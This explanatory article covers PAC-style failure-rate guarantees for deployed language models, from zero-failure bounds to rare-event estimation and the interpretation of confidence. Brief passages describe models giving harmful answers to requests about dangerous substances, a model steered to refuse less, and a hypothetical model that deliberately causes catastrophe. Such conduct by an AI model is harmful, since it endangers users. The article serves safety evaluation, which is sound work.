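# What PAC-style high-probability guarantees promise about a deployed model

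## The parts of a probably-approximately-correct guarantee

A PAC-style ("probably approximately correct") guarantee is a statement from statistical learning theory about how often, or how badly, a predictive model errs. It contains two numbers. The first is an upper limit on the model's average error, which is the "approximately correct" part. The second is an upper limit on the chance that an unlucky sample has made the first number wrong, which is the "probably" part. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced the idea in 1984 to study what machines can learn from examples. Researchers now compute statements of the same form for language models, as Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) did in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* for guardrail models, which read another model's replies and decide whether they are safe.

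Suppose an assistant gives medical advice to the public. Its operator draws 3,000 conversations at random from the assistant's traffic and gives them to a labeler, meaning the person, panel or model that decides whether a case counts as a failure. The labeler judges none of them harmful. The operator can then state with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the assistant's conversations are harmful. This bound comes from a standard calculation that uses only the sample size, the absence of failures and the confidence level. A guarantee like this, for one trained model and with its numbers filled in, is a certificate.

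### The sentence in full

The general form is this: with probability at least $1-\delta$ over a sample $S$ of $n$ independent draws from $D$, the risk of $h$ under $D$ is at most $\varepsilon$. In symbols,

$$\Pr_{S\sim D^n}\left[R_D(h)\le\varepsilon\right]\ \ge\ 1-\delta,\qquad R_D(h)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\left[\ell(h,z)\right],$$

where $z$ is a single case, here one conversation.

The letter $h$ is the model, which for a deployed assistant means more than its weights. Lamb and colleagues certify judges that read another model's output, and the certificates hold only while that model's weights, decoding procedure, system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and mix of incoming prompts stay the same. A change to any of these requires a new calculation. If an operator rewrites the medical assistant's system prompt after certifying it, the assistant counts as a different one under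 the theorem.

$D$ is the reference distribution, the population of cases from which the data came and to which the bound applies. The bound doesn't require knowing the form of $D$. The cases may be adversarial, as in one of the guardrail study's datasets, which consists entirely of attempts to bypass a model's safety training. $D$ may also be very narrow. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) fixes a single prompt and varies only the model's random choice of words, so its $D$ is the distribution of replies to that prompt. A harm rate of 0.1% on that distribution has almost no bearing on the harm rate over a month of traffic, even though both results can be reported in the same words.

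$S$ is the certification sample, and the guarantee requires its draws to be independent. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls independent sampling the only unverifiable assumption in his framework, and every result in it depends on that assumption. In his running example of rain prediction, he accepts independence as a fair approximation for days that are well apart. With text, the difficulty is deciding what counts as one draw. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, treat a whole document as one draw because the words inside a document depend on each other. By the same reasoning, each conversation with the medical assistant is one draw, so the operator has 3,000 draws even if the 3,000 conversations contain 20,000 messages.

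The loss $\ell$ is a number that measures how badly the model did on a case. The risk $R_D(h)$ is the expected loss over $D$. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the risk is the probability of failure. The operator can't compute the risk because $D$ is unknown, but can compute the empirical risk $\hat R_S(h)$, the average loss on the sample, which is zero in the example.

Other losses can greatly change what the guarantee means. *PAC Reasoning* (2025) concerns models that save computation by skipping some of their step-by-step thinking, and its loss compares the answer of a model that skips steps with the answer of the full model, which always thinks. A small risk then means that the model that skips steps does little worse than the full one. If the full model gives dangerous medical advice and the other model repeats it word for word, the loss on that case is zero.

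The accuracy parameter $\varepsilon$ is the largest risk that the guarantee allows, 0.1% in the example. The confidence parameter $\delta$, 5% in the example, is an upper limit on the probability that the procedure issues a false bound. That probability is taken over random draws of the data, so $\delta$ describes the procedure rather than this one assistant.

### Valiant's learner and the deployer's model

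The original definition, in *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984), describes when a class of yes-or-no rules is learnable. A machine trying to learn a hidden rule can request random positive examples, which arrive with whatever frequencies they have in nature, and can ask an oracle whether a particular case satisfies the rule. The class is learnable if one polynomial-time algorithm succeeds for every rule in the class and every distribution of examples. Success means that, with high probability, the algorithm produces a rule that never answers yes wrongly and misses only a small fraction of the true cases. Valiant used one parameter to control both the probability of success and the fraction missed, and remarked that two separate parameters would be more precise. Those two parameters are now written $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$.

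Valiant's illustration is an urn that holds a great many marbles of $S$ different types. He proved that $2h(S+\ln h)$ draws are enough to make the probability above 99% that the types drawn account for at least 99% of the marbles, where $h$ is the adjustable number, 100 in this case. For ten types, that comes to about 2,920 draws. The result holds whatever the proportions of the types in the urn, which is why it is called distribution-free. It doesn't include which types make up the missing 1%.

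Nobody has proved that a trained assistant's training would have succeeded on every distribution, but its operator doesn't need such a proof, because the training is over and there is only one model to assess. In an appendix, Langford contrasts his results with theorems in Valiant's model, which have the form "after $m$ examples, learning will be achieved" and require the assumption that the problem belongs to some known class. His results drop that assumption, but they only bound the error of an existing classifier and cannot establish in advance whether learning is possible.

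The phrase "for every distribution" applies to both Valiant's definition and a certificate, and it is easy to misread. In Valiant's definition, it means that the algorithm works for any distribution, given fresh examples from it. In a certificate, it means that the method of calculating the bound is valid for any $D$. It never means that the trained model performs well on every distribution, so the 0.1% applies only to the traffic that the operator sampled from.

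### Three guarantees of the same form

Three procedures lead to a sentence of this shape, and they differ in what has to be settled before anyone looks at the data.

**Held-out test bounds.** The model is final, and the sample played no part in making it. The simplest formula comes from an inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding: with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_D(h)\ \le\ \hat R_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

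The medical assistant's certificate is a held-out test bound. In this kind of bound, the true failure rate is at most the observed rate plus a margin that shrinks as the sample grows. When the sample contains no failures, the bound improves to $\ln(1/\delta)/n$. Neither formula depends on the model's size or training. Langford gives the example of a classifier that always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 days out of 100. At $\delta=0.1$, the square-root formula, applied in both directions, puts its true error between 26% and 50%. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution narrows this to between 30% and 47%, and the advantage of the exact method grows as the observed error approaches zero.

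**Learning bounds.** Here the same data serve for training and for certification. The trouble is that training selects a model because it does well on $S$, so the empirical risk flatters it. The remedy is to pay for the selection. Before seeing any data, the analyst assigns a probability $P(h)$ to every model that training could produce, and the bound becomes

$$R_D(h)\ \le\ \hat R_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

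If all $|H|$ candidates get equal probability, the new term is $\ln|H|$. More often the analyst fixes a code for describing models and gives a model that takes $b$ bits the probability $2^{-b}$, so each bit adds $\ln 2$, about 0.69, to the numerator. Shorter descriptions add less because there are fewer of them, and so fewer chances for a bad model among them to look good by luck.

*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) contains a short proof for models that make no errors on the sample. The probability that a model with true error rate $u$ makes no mistakes on $n$ independent cases is $(1-u)^n$, which is at most $e^{-un}$. The proof assigns each candidate $h$ a share $\delta P(h)$ of the permitted failure probability $\delta$, and these shares add up to at most $\delta$. Setting $e^{-un}$ equal to $\delta P(h)$ and solving for $u$ gives an error rate of at most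 $(\ln(1/P(h))+\ln(1/\delta))/n$.

Suppose the operator had tuned the assistant on the 3,000 conversations and then found no harm in them. If 80 bits are enough to describe what the tuning changed, this formula gives an upper bound of 1.9% on the harm rate, compared with 0.1% for the held-out certificate. At 1,000 bits the bound is 23%. Beyond roughly 4,300 bits it exceeds 100% and becomes vacuous, since it would hold for any model. These descriptions are tiny by the standards of language models. The bounds are usable at all only because the base model adds no bits to the description, which requires the analyst to fix the base model without reference to the sample.

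Lamb and colleagues reduced the trainable part of one eight-billion-parameter guardrail to 80 bits. With LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, describing the trainable part took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits for the largest dataset, and the bounds were vacuous even with some 300,000 labeled examples. For a compressed one-billion-parameter guardrail, the certified error with 792 examples was 39.4%, compared with 20.4% on separate test data. With 300,567 examples, the two figures were 22.6% and 21.3%.

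A learning bound doesn't require setting aside data for testing, which matters when labels are scarce. But on the two smallest datasets in the guardrail study, held-out bounds became tighter than learning bounds once the researchers set aside only about a tenth of the training data. An operator who can sample fresh traffic and only wants to know the failure rate will usually do better with a held-out test.

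**Calibrated thresholds.** The third procedure leaves the model unchanged and uses data to choose a setting for the system around it. The medical assistant might have a filter that scores each draft reply for danger and refers the user to a clinician when the score passes a threshold $\lambda$. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a general method for choosing $\lambda$, known as risk control. Whoever applies the method first sets a risk limit and a confidence level $1-\delta$. The procedure then tests, for each candidate threshold, the hypothesis that the risk is above the limit, correcting for the number of thresholds tried. It keeps the thresholds for which the data reject this hypothesis. For any threshold it keeps, the risk is within the limit with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration data. Sometimes it keeps none, and then it gives no guarantee.

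Such a guarantee applies to the model and its threshold together, and it holds no matter how poor the model is. An assistant that often drafts harmful replies can meet a strict limit on harmful replies sent if it refers nearly everyone to a clinician instead.

Conformal prediction, a closely related method, gives a set of answers instead of a single one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the usual version for a classifier. The user takes about 500 fresh labeled cases and scores each by how little probability the model gave to the right class. The user then finds the level that about 95% of these scores fall at or below, and for each new case reports every class whose score is within that level. The reported set contains the right answer with probability at least 95%.

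That 95% corresponds more closely to the 99.9% of harmless conversations in the medical assistant's certificate than to the certificate's 95% confidence. It averages over the calibration data and the new case together, so there is no separate $\delta$. It is also a marginal guarantee, meaning that it holds on average over all inputs. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) give the example of a doctor who tells each patient what fall in blood pressure to expect from a drug. The 95% applies to the doctor's statements across everyone who might come to the clinic.

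### Questions for any such sentence

Someone who reads that a model fails at most 0.1% of the time, with 95% confidence, should be able to get answers to the following questions.

- Which number is the failure rate and which is the confidence? The letters are no help: $\alpha$ is the limit on risk in *Learn then Test* and the confidence parameter in *PAC Reasoning*.
- What exactly did the certifier hold fixed, and has any of it changed since?
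- From which population did the cases come, and how did someone draw them?
- What is one draw: a word, a message, a conversation, a user?
- What does the loss measure, and against whose judgment or which model's answers?
- Did anyone use the sample earlier, to train the model, to choose between versions or to set a threshold? If so, where in the formula is the charge for that?
- Over whom does the rate average, and could the failures all fall on the same few people?

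## The accuracy parameter as a rate of failure

The accuracy parameter $\varepsilon$ limits how often a model fails in the long run, but it does not rule out failure in any particular conversation. Even with the medical assistant's limit of 0.1%, a question about combining two particular drugs could get a dangerous answer every time, as long as few enough people ask it.

The accuracy parameter $\varepsilon$ also doesn't determine when failures happen. Suppose the assistant handles a million conversations in ten days and the operator sampled from all ten. A thousand harmful ones could come at a hundred a day, or all on the day after a television programme about one drug. It also doesn't limit how bad the failures are. When the loss is 1 for any failure, a reply that causes a day of nausea counts as much as one that causes a death. Mohandas (2026) notes in *Chance-Constrained Inference for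 Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* that constraints of this kind control how often violations happen, not how large they are.

### The zero-failure calculation

The 0.1% in the assistant's certificate follows from the chance of a clean sample, which is $(1-p)^n$ if the true failure rate is $p$. The operator looks for the largest $p$ that still gives a clean sample a probability of at least $\delta$:

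$$(1-p)^n=\delta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-\delta^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

With 3,000 conversations and $\delta=0.05$, this gives 0.0998%. If the failure rate were any higher, the probability of seeing no failures in 3,000 conversations would be below 5%.

Because $\ln 20$ is almost exactly 3, the bound at 95% confidence is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. So 300 clean cases give a bound of 1%, and 30,000 give 0.01%. Raising the confidence only increases the 3 to 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%, whereas every tenfold cut in $\varepsilon$ takes ten times as many clean cases.

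Published bounds for the same data can differ slightly because some analysts want a lower limit as well as an upper one. Nazeri and colleagues split $\delta$ between the two, so their upper limit for a sample with no failures is $1-(\delta/2)^{1/n}$, or 0.12% for 3,000 conversations.

If the labeler does find failures, the usual tool is the Clopper–Pearson bound. For $x$ failures in $n$ cases, the upper limit is the rate $p$ at which a count of $x$ or fewer would have probability $\delta$:

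$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}=\delta.$$

With $x=0$, this reduces to the zero-failure formula. One harmful conversation among the 3,000 raises the bound from 0.10% to 0.16%, three raise it to 0.26%, and ten raise it to 0.56%. An operator who wants to certify 0.1% while allowing for one failure has to plan for about 4,740 conversations, or about 7,750 to allow for three. An operator who repairs the fault behind a failure can't leave that failure out of the count, because the repaired assistant is a different model and its count starts from zero.

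A model also needs a true harm rate far below the limit to have a good chance of passing. If the assistant's true rate were 0.05%, half of what the certificate allows, 3,000 random conversations would all be harmless only 22% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, it would need a true rate of about 0.0035%. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that the model exceeds the limit.

### From rates to counts

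A limit of 0.1% allows an average of 1,000 harmful conversations per million. If the failures are independent, the actual count will usually fall within about 60 of the average. Whether 1,000 is tolerable depends on the harm and on what people would otherwise have done, neither of which the formula includes.

Even a small failure rate can produce many failures in a large deployment. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. The table compares the testing each limit requires with the number of failures it would allow in one day at that volume, counting each message as one use.

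| Limit on the failure rate | Clean draws needed at 95% confidence | Failures allowed in 2.5 billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2.5 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 2,500 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 2 or 3 |

For some behaviors even one failure is too many, so the useful number is the chance of at least one failure in $n$ uses, $1-(1-p)^n$. With a true failure rate $p$ of one in a million and a million uses, the expected number of failures is one, but the chance of at least one is 63%, because some batches of a million contain two or three failures and others contain none. In a footnote to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) approximate this chance by $np$, which is 1 in this example, but the approximation is accurate only when $np$ is well below 1.

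By the same formula, a clean test implies little about a deployment of the same size. After 3,000 clean conversations, the certificate still allows a failure rate of 0.1%, and at that rate there is a 95% chance that at least one of the next 3,000 conversations will be harmful. To certify that a planned deployment has at most a 5% chance of any failure, the operator needs nearly sixty times as many clean test cases as there will be uses, or about 58 million for a million uses.

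### One in a billion

Other industries ask for very low failure rates. He, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, cite a threshold of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour for aircraft. Certifying by sampling that a model fails at most once in a billion uses takes about three billion draws without a failure.

Butler and Finelli worked through this problem for software in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a flight system that may fail with probability $10^{-9}$ in a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They wrote that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

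One possible shortcut is the reliability growth model. Engineers remove bugs one at a time, record how the failure rate falls, and extend the trend. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

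Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, a system that receives one input a day and that engineers can test in a tenth of a second per input. Testing it would take only about 1.3 years. They doubted that this would help much, partly because someone also has to check each answer, which often takes longer than running the program.

A chatbot comes close to their exception. Its developer can run thousands of copies at once, and three billion messages is little more than a day of the traffic that Liu and colleagues cite. Labeling the messages takes far longer, since a reviewer who spent one minute on each would need about 5,700 years without a break. A second model could label them much faster, but the bound would then apply to what that model labels a failure.

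Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined whether other evidence could fill the gap, including reliability growth, testing without failures, models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. They concluded that combining these lets engineers validate higher levels of reliability, but not high enough to solve the problem. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

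One response is to make formal use of what experts believe before testing starts. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that expert judgment will inevitably play a part in such claims, and look for cautious ways to reason from it. A small calculation shows how much testing a prior belief can save. Suppose an expert gives probability $\theta$ to the system having no fault of the relevant kind at all. In the least favorable case, the remaining probability all falls on a failure rate just above $\varepsilon$. After $n$ clean draws, Bayes's rule puts the probability that the rate exceeds $\varepsilon$ at

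$$\frac{(1-\theta)\,e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta+(1-\theta)\,e^{-\varepsilon n}}.$$

For a limit of one failure in a billion, an expert who starts 90% sure that the model meets it needs about 750 million clean draws, a quarter of the original number, to reduce the remaining doubt to 5%. An expert who starts 50% sure still needs 2.9 billion, and one who starts 95% sure needs none. The prior belief replaces draws, so it needs its own support, such as a proof about the design.

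That support is hard to find for language models, which choose their words at random from a distribution that rarely gives any word a probability of zero. Nazeri and colleagues point out that the probability of a harmful output is rarely exactly zero. The expert could instead believe only that the rate is below $\varepsilon$. But in the least favorable case the rate is just below $\varepsilon$, and clean draws can't distinguish that from a rate just above it, so the calculation doesn't reduce the number of draws needed.

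### Estimating rates too low to sample

Butler and Finelli's argument about test time assumes that testers see only the software's inputs and outputs. A language model's developer can also read the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), calculate the probability of each word, and deliberately change the model's behavior. Several research groups have used this access to estimate failure rates far lower than they could have measured by sampling within their budgets.

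The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) proposes estimating how often a model would trigger a catastrophe detector without having to find an input that triggers it. In the simplest version, the analyst models the inputs with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, then works through the network one layer at a time, finding the Gaussian that best fits each layer's activations. The distribution at the final layer gives the estimated probability that the detector fires.

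Suppose the detector fires only when 20 internal features are active together, and each is active on one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives a rate of $10^{-40}$, which is far too low to check by sampling. But the true rate would be one in a hundred if a single cause activated all of them together. Butler and Finelli objected to the same assumption of independence in aviation software. Two programs that each fail once in 30,000 inputs will fail together about once in a billion if their failures are independent, but no experiment can establish that independence at such low rates.

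The Alignment Research Center acknowledges weaknesses in its layer-by-layer estimation method. It gives the example of a two-layer network that computes the same complicated yes-or-no function twice and checks whether the answers agree. The answers always agree, but the method treats them as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of agreement. The method gives no proven bound, and accurate estimates for arbitrary networks are probably out of reach because the general problem is at least NP-hard. The researchers hope for estimates good enough to distinguish a model that sometimes deliberately causes a catastrophe from one that never does. In their experiments up to that point, they had not outperformed importance sampling, an older method.

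Importance sampling makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. The analyst draws cases from a substitute distribution $q$ that produces many failures. Each failure then counts in proportion to how likely the case was under the original distribution $p$ compared with $q$:

$$\hat p_{\text{fail}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\ell(x_i),$$

where $\ell$ is the 1-or-0 loss. If the substitute makes a certain failure a thousand times more likely, each occurrence counts as a thousandth. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is the true rate.

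Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared the two approaches in cases where they could measure the right answer. They used small language models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token (a word or piece of a word) first. They measured the true rates using about four billion random samples, and picked tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was then limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for most of these events to occur even once under ordinary sampling.

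Two of their methods were forms of importance sampling that search for inputs likely to produce the token. A third split each of 65,000 recorded activations into two parts and recombined every first part with every second part, which yields more than four billion artificial cases if the parts are independent. On the four-layer model, the better importance sampler had an average loss of 1.48, compared with 2.16 for the recombination method and 2.62 for the best constant guess. An estimate with a loss of 1.48 is either about four times too low or eleven times too high, while one with a loss of 2.62 is either five times too low or 36 times too high. More samples improved the recombination method only up to a point, which Wu and Hilton attribute to the independence assumption.

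Even these errors make the methods look more accurate than they are. Many of the raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output with a curve fitted to known true rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody has those rates for a deployed model. They propose a scoring method that can handle estimates of zero, and a new estimator that approaches the rare event in stages and multiplies the stages' probabilities. The estimator's theoretical guarantee holds only to the extent that its fitted model of the activations is correct. It was more accurate than recombination on two of the three networks and about as accurate on the third. But when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, recombination could score better, because it tends to overestimate.

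Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) come closer to what a deployer needs in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They use a small set of queries to forecast the worst case in a larger one. For each query in the small set, they measure the probability $p$ that the model responds with the unwanted behavior and convert it to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score is roughly linear in that score. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the larger set.

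The method was tested on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the estimates of the highest probability among the queries were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all tested combinations of set sizes, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other wordings of the same instructions.

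These forecasts are estimates that depend on a model of the tail. The line is fitted to only ten points, and no theorem guarantees that it stays straight beyond them. The researchers checked this over at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They suggest that forecasts for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on the same plot. That may be right, but 900 queries contain no evidence about a kind of request that appears once in ten million.

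Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the model's replies, one query at a time. They sample from an unsafe version of the same model, created by adding a vector to its activations that makes it less likely to refuse. To limit the distortion, they blend in the original model's word probabilities or switch back to the original after the first few words. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

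The study also shows how much a single test answer can miss. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Small changes in wording also mattered. Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million for one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes and 19% for a paraphrase of it.

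The comparison with direct sampling supports the method only for rates high enough to measure with 10,000 samples per query. The researchers used that many to calculate the reference values, and they left out queries for which no sampled answer was harmful. They also report an estimate as low as $5\times10^{-12}$, which is too low to check with 10,000 samples.

An unbiased estimate is not necessarily a bound, and it may be far off in most runs. Suppose a model gives one style of harmful reply with probability 1 in 10,000 and another style with probability 1 in 1,000. The unsafe version produces plenty of the first style but the second only once in a million replies. Almost every run of 500 samples will then estimate the total at about 1 in 10,000, which is eleven times too low. About one run in 2,000 will include a reply of the second style, and that reply gets so much weight that the estimated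 probability jumps to about 2. These rare high estimates make the average over all runs correct. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes this problem as under-coverage, and warns that the estimate can collapse even while the unsafe version is producing many failures.

Liu and colleagues generate many replies in parallel from the original model rather than a substitute. At intervals, they pause to copy the partial replies that seem to be heading towards the rare event and drop some of the others, adjusting the weights so that the total probability stays the same. They prove that the resulting estimate is unbiased and that its error approaches a bell curve as the number of parallel replies grows. They do not prove an upper limit on the failure rate for any finite number of replies.

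Importance sampling could produce a PAC-style bound if someone proved that the substitute makes every harmful reply at least, say, a million times more likely than the original model does. Then 3,000 clean draws from the substitute would limit its harm rate to 0.1% and the original model's to one in a billion. None of these studies proves such a factor, and it would have to hold even for harmful replies that nobody has seen yet.

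## The confidence parameter and the one model in hand

The medical assistant's operator states with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of its conversations are harmful. The 95% describes the test. If the true harm rate is above 0.1%, fewer than 5% of random samples of 3,000 conversations will be free of harm, so the operator would rarely obtain this certificate by luck. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that this assistant meets the limit, because once the operator has drawn the sample, the bound is either true or false.

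The two readings can differ greatly. Suppose a company tests 1,000 assistants, all with a true harm rate of 0.15%. About 11 will produce a clean sample and receive the 0.1% certificate, and all 11 certificates will be false. If all 1,000 had a true rate of 0.05%, about 223 would receive the certificate, and every certificate would be true. Both outcomes are consistent with a $\delta$ of 5%, because $\delta$ bounds only how often an assistant with a true rate above 0.1% passes the test. The share of passing assistants with a true rate above 0.1% also depends on which assistants the company submits for testing.

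### What to believe after a clean test

Jerzy Neyman, who laid the formal foundation for confidence intervals in 1937, asked whether the confidence level is the probability that a particular interval, already computed, contains the true value. He answered "obviously in the negative", as quoted in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2016). In Neyman's view, the user decides to behave as if the value lay in the interval, and this decision involves no belief about the value. Morey and colleagues call the belief that the confidence level is such a probability the "fundamental confidence fallacy" and find it in textbooks and in the work of prominent advocates of confidence intervals.

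Neyman's reading suits a regulator who has to set a rule for many assistants. If the regulator approves every assistant that passes the test, on average at most 5% of those that exceed the limit will be approved, and the regulator needs no opinion about any single one. This reading suits the operator less well, because she has one assistant and wants to know whether to release it.

The statistician Arthur Bowley raised this problem when Neyman first presented the theory in 1934, and wondered whether the confidence was a "confidence trick". Bowley said that the user knows only that either the true value is within the limits or something improbable has happened. To weigh these two possibilities, the user has to judge how likely the different values were beforehand. For the medical assistant, the improbable event is a clean sample from an assistant that exceeds the limit. If almost every earlier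 version exceeded it, that event may be the better explanation.

**Recognizable subsets.** Another objection is that the confidence level can ignore information in the data. Instead of testing the assistant, an operator could roll a twenty-sided die, reporting a harm rate of exactly zero on a 1 and a harm rate of at most 100% on any other number. This is a valid 95% procedure, since the report is true at least 19 times in 20. But readers can see which report they got, and a die roll gives them no reason to be 95% confident that the harm rate is zero. Morey and colleagues use a similar trivial procedure to show that the right long-run frequency is not enough to make an interval useful.

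*Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets* (Pawitan, Lee and Lee, 2021) gives an example in which the data do bear on the question. Someone draws two numbers at random, with replacement, from an unknown whole number $\theta$ and its two neighbors, $\theta-1$ and $\theta+1$. The interval from the smaller draw to the larger contains $\theta$ in 7 of 9 cases, or 78%. But if the draws are 3 and 5, $\theta$ must be 4, so the interval certainly contains it. If both draws are 3, the interval contains only 3, which equals $\theta$ one time in three.

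The distance between the draws therefore sorts the samples into groups for which 78% is consistently too low or too high. Statisticians call these groups recognizable or relevant subsets, and they usually cite Buehler's *Some Validity Criteria for Statistical Inferences* (1959) for the criterion. Pawitan and colleagues call a feature of the data relevant if, among samples with that feature, the interval's coverage differs from the stated level in the same direction and by at least some fixed amount, whatever the true value is. Someone who offers bets at the stated level will lose money in the long run to anyone who notices the feature.

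The zero-failure bound passes this test in the direction that matters for safety. With 3,000 conversations, the lowest upper limit the operator can report is 0.0998%. If the assistant's true harm rate is below that, any limit the operator reports is correct. So no feature of the sample can push coverage below the stated confidence level at every possible harm rate.

A feature can still matter for a particular assistant. Suppose 1% of the conversations are about drug combinations, 12% of those are harmful, and no others are. The overall harm rate is 0.12%, and a random sample of 3,000 has a 2.7% chance of being clean. But if the sample includes only 20 conversations about drug combinations, instead of the typical 30, the chance of a clean result is about 8%. An operator who knows how common such questions are can notice this shortfall and should then trust the clean result less.

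Pawitan and colleagues think confidence can sometimes apply to the interval in hand. They prove that no relevant subsets remain if the confidence comes from the full likelihood, which uses all the information in the data about the unknown value. Their theorem assumes a statistic that varies continuously, so it doesn't directly cover a count of failures.

**The Bayesian alternative.** A Bayesian begins with a probability for each possible harm rate, called a prior, and updates it with the data. The result, called the posterior, is a probability about this assistant, so it answers the operator's question. In the simplest case, the prior is uniform, so that every rate between 0 and 100% is equally plausible. After $n$ clean cases, the probability that the rate exceeds $\varepsilon$ is then

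$$\Pr(p>\varepsilon\mid n\text{ clean cases})=(1-\varepsilon)^{n+1}.$$

After 3,000 clean conversations, a reader who started with a uniform prior would assign a 5% probability to a failure rate above 0.09977%. The limit in the certificate is 0.09981%. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals – A commentary* raises the possibility that some distinctions in the debate over confidence intervals have no practical importance, and for this reader the distinction between confidence and posterior probability has none here.

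A uniform prior is an odd belief about a medical assistant, since it implies an expected harm rate of 50%. Its pessimism makes the result more persuasive, because anyone whose prior density never rises with the harm rate can also be at least 95% sure after the test that the rate is within the 0.1% limit.

Other priors lead to very different conclusions. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the harm rate is zero or one in 100,000. An assistant with the higher rate would produce 3,000 clean conversations 97% of the time, so the probability of that rate falls only from 50% to about 49%:

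$$\frac{0.5\times0.9704}{0.5\times0.9704+0.5\times1}\approx0.4925.$$

This reader was certain before the test that the rate was below 0.1%, and has learned almost nothing from it. Reducing the probability of the higher rate to 5% would take about 294,000 clean conversations.

A more suspicious reader who has seen earlier versions of the assistant might think there is a 90% chance that its harm rate is 0.15% and a 10% chance that it is 0.05%. A clean sample is about twenty times more likely at the lower rate, but after a clean test this reader would still put the probability that the certificate is false at 31%.

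All these readers use the same probability of a clean sample at each harm rate. An operator should therefore publish the number of conversations and failures as well as the bound, so that readers can combine them with their own priors. The frequentist guarantee doesn't depend on a prior, which is valuable when an operator and a regulator disagree about one. But it doesn't give either of them the probability that this assistant meets the limit.

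### How operators buy and spend confidence

Making $\delta$ much smaller takes relatively few extra cases. The number of clean cases needed grows with $\ln(1/\delta)$, so each tenfold cut in $\delta$ adds the same number, about 2,300 at a limit of 0.1%. A $\delta$ of one in a million takes about 13,800 clean conversations, and one in a billion takes about 20,700, which is only about seven times the original 3,000.

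When $\delta$ is this small, it no longer measures the main source of doubt. Setting $\delta$ to one in a billion doesn't reduce, for example, a 1% chance that a logging error kept the harmful conversations out of the sample. A small $\delta$ is more useful for guaranteeing many statements at once.

Suppose an operator runs twenty tests at 95% confidence, each on an independent sample, and every true rate is just above its limit. On average, one test will still produce a false certificate, and the chance of at least one is 64%. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that tests 50 website changes, each with a 1% chance of a false positive. If none of the changes works, the retailer has a 39.5% chance of declaring at least one a success.

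The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides $\delta$ equally among the $K$ statements. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

$$\Pr(\text{at least one false statement})\ \le\ K\times\frac{\delta}{K}=\delta.$$

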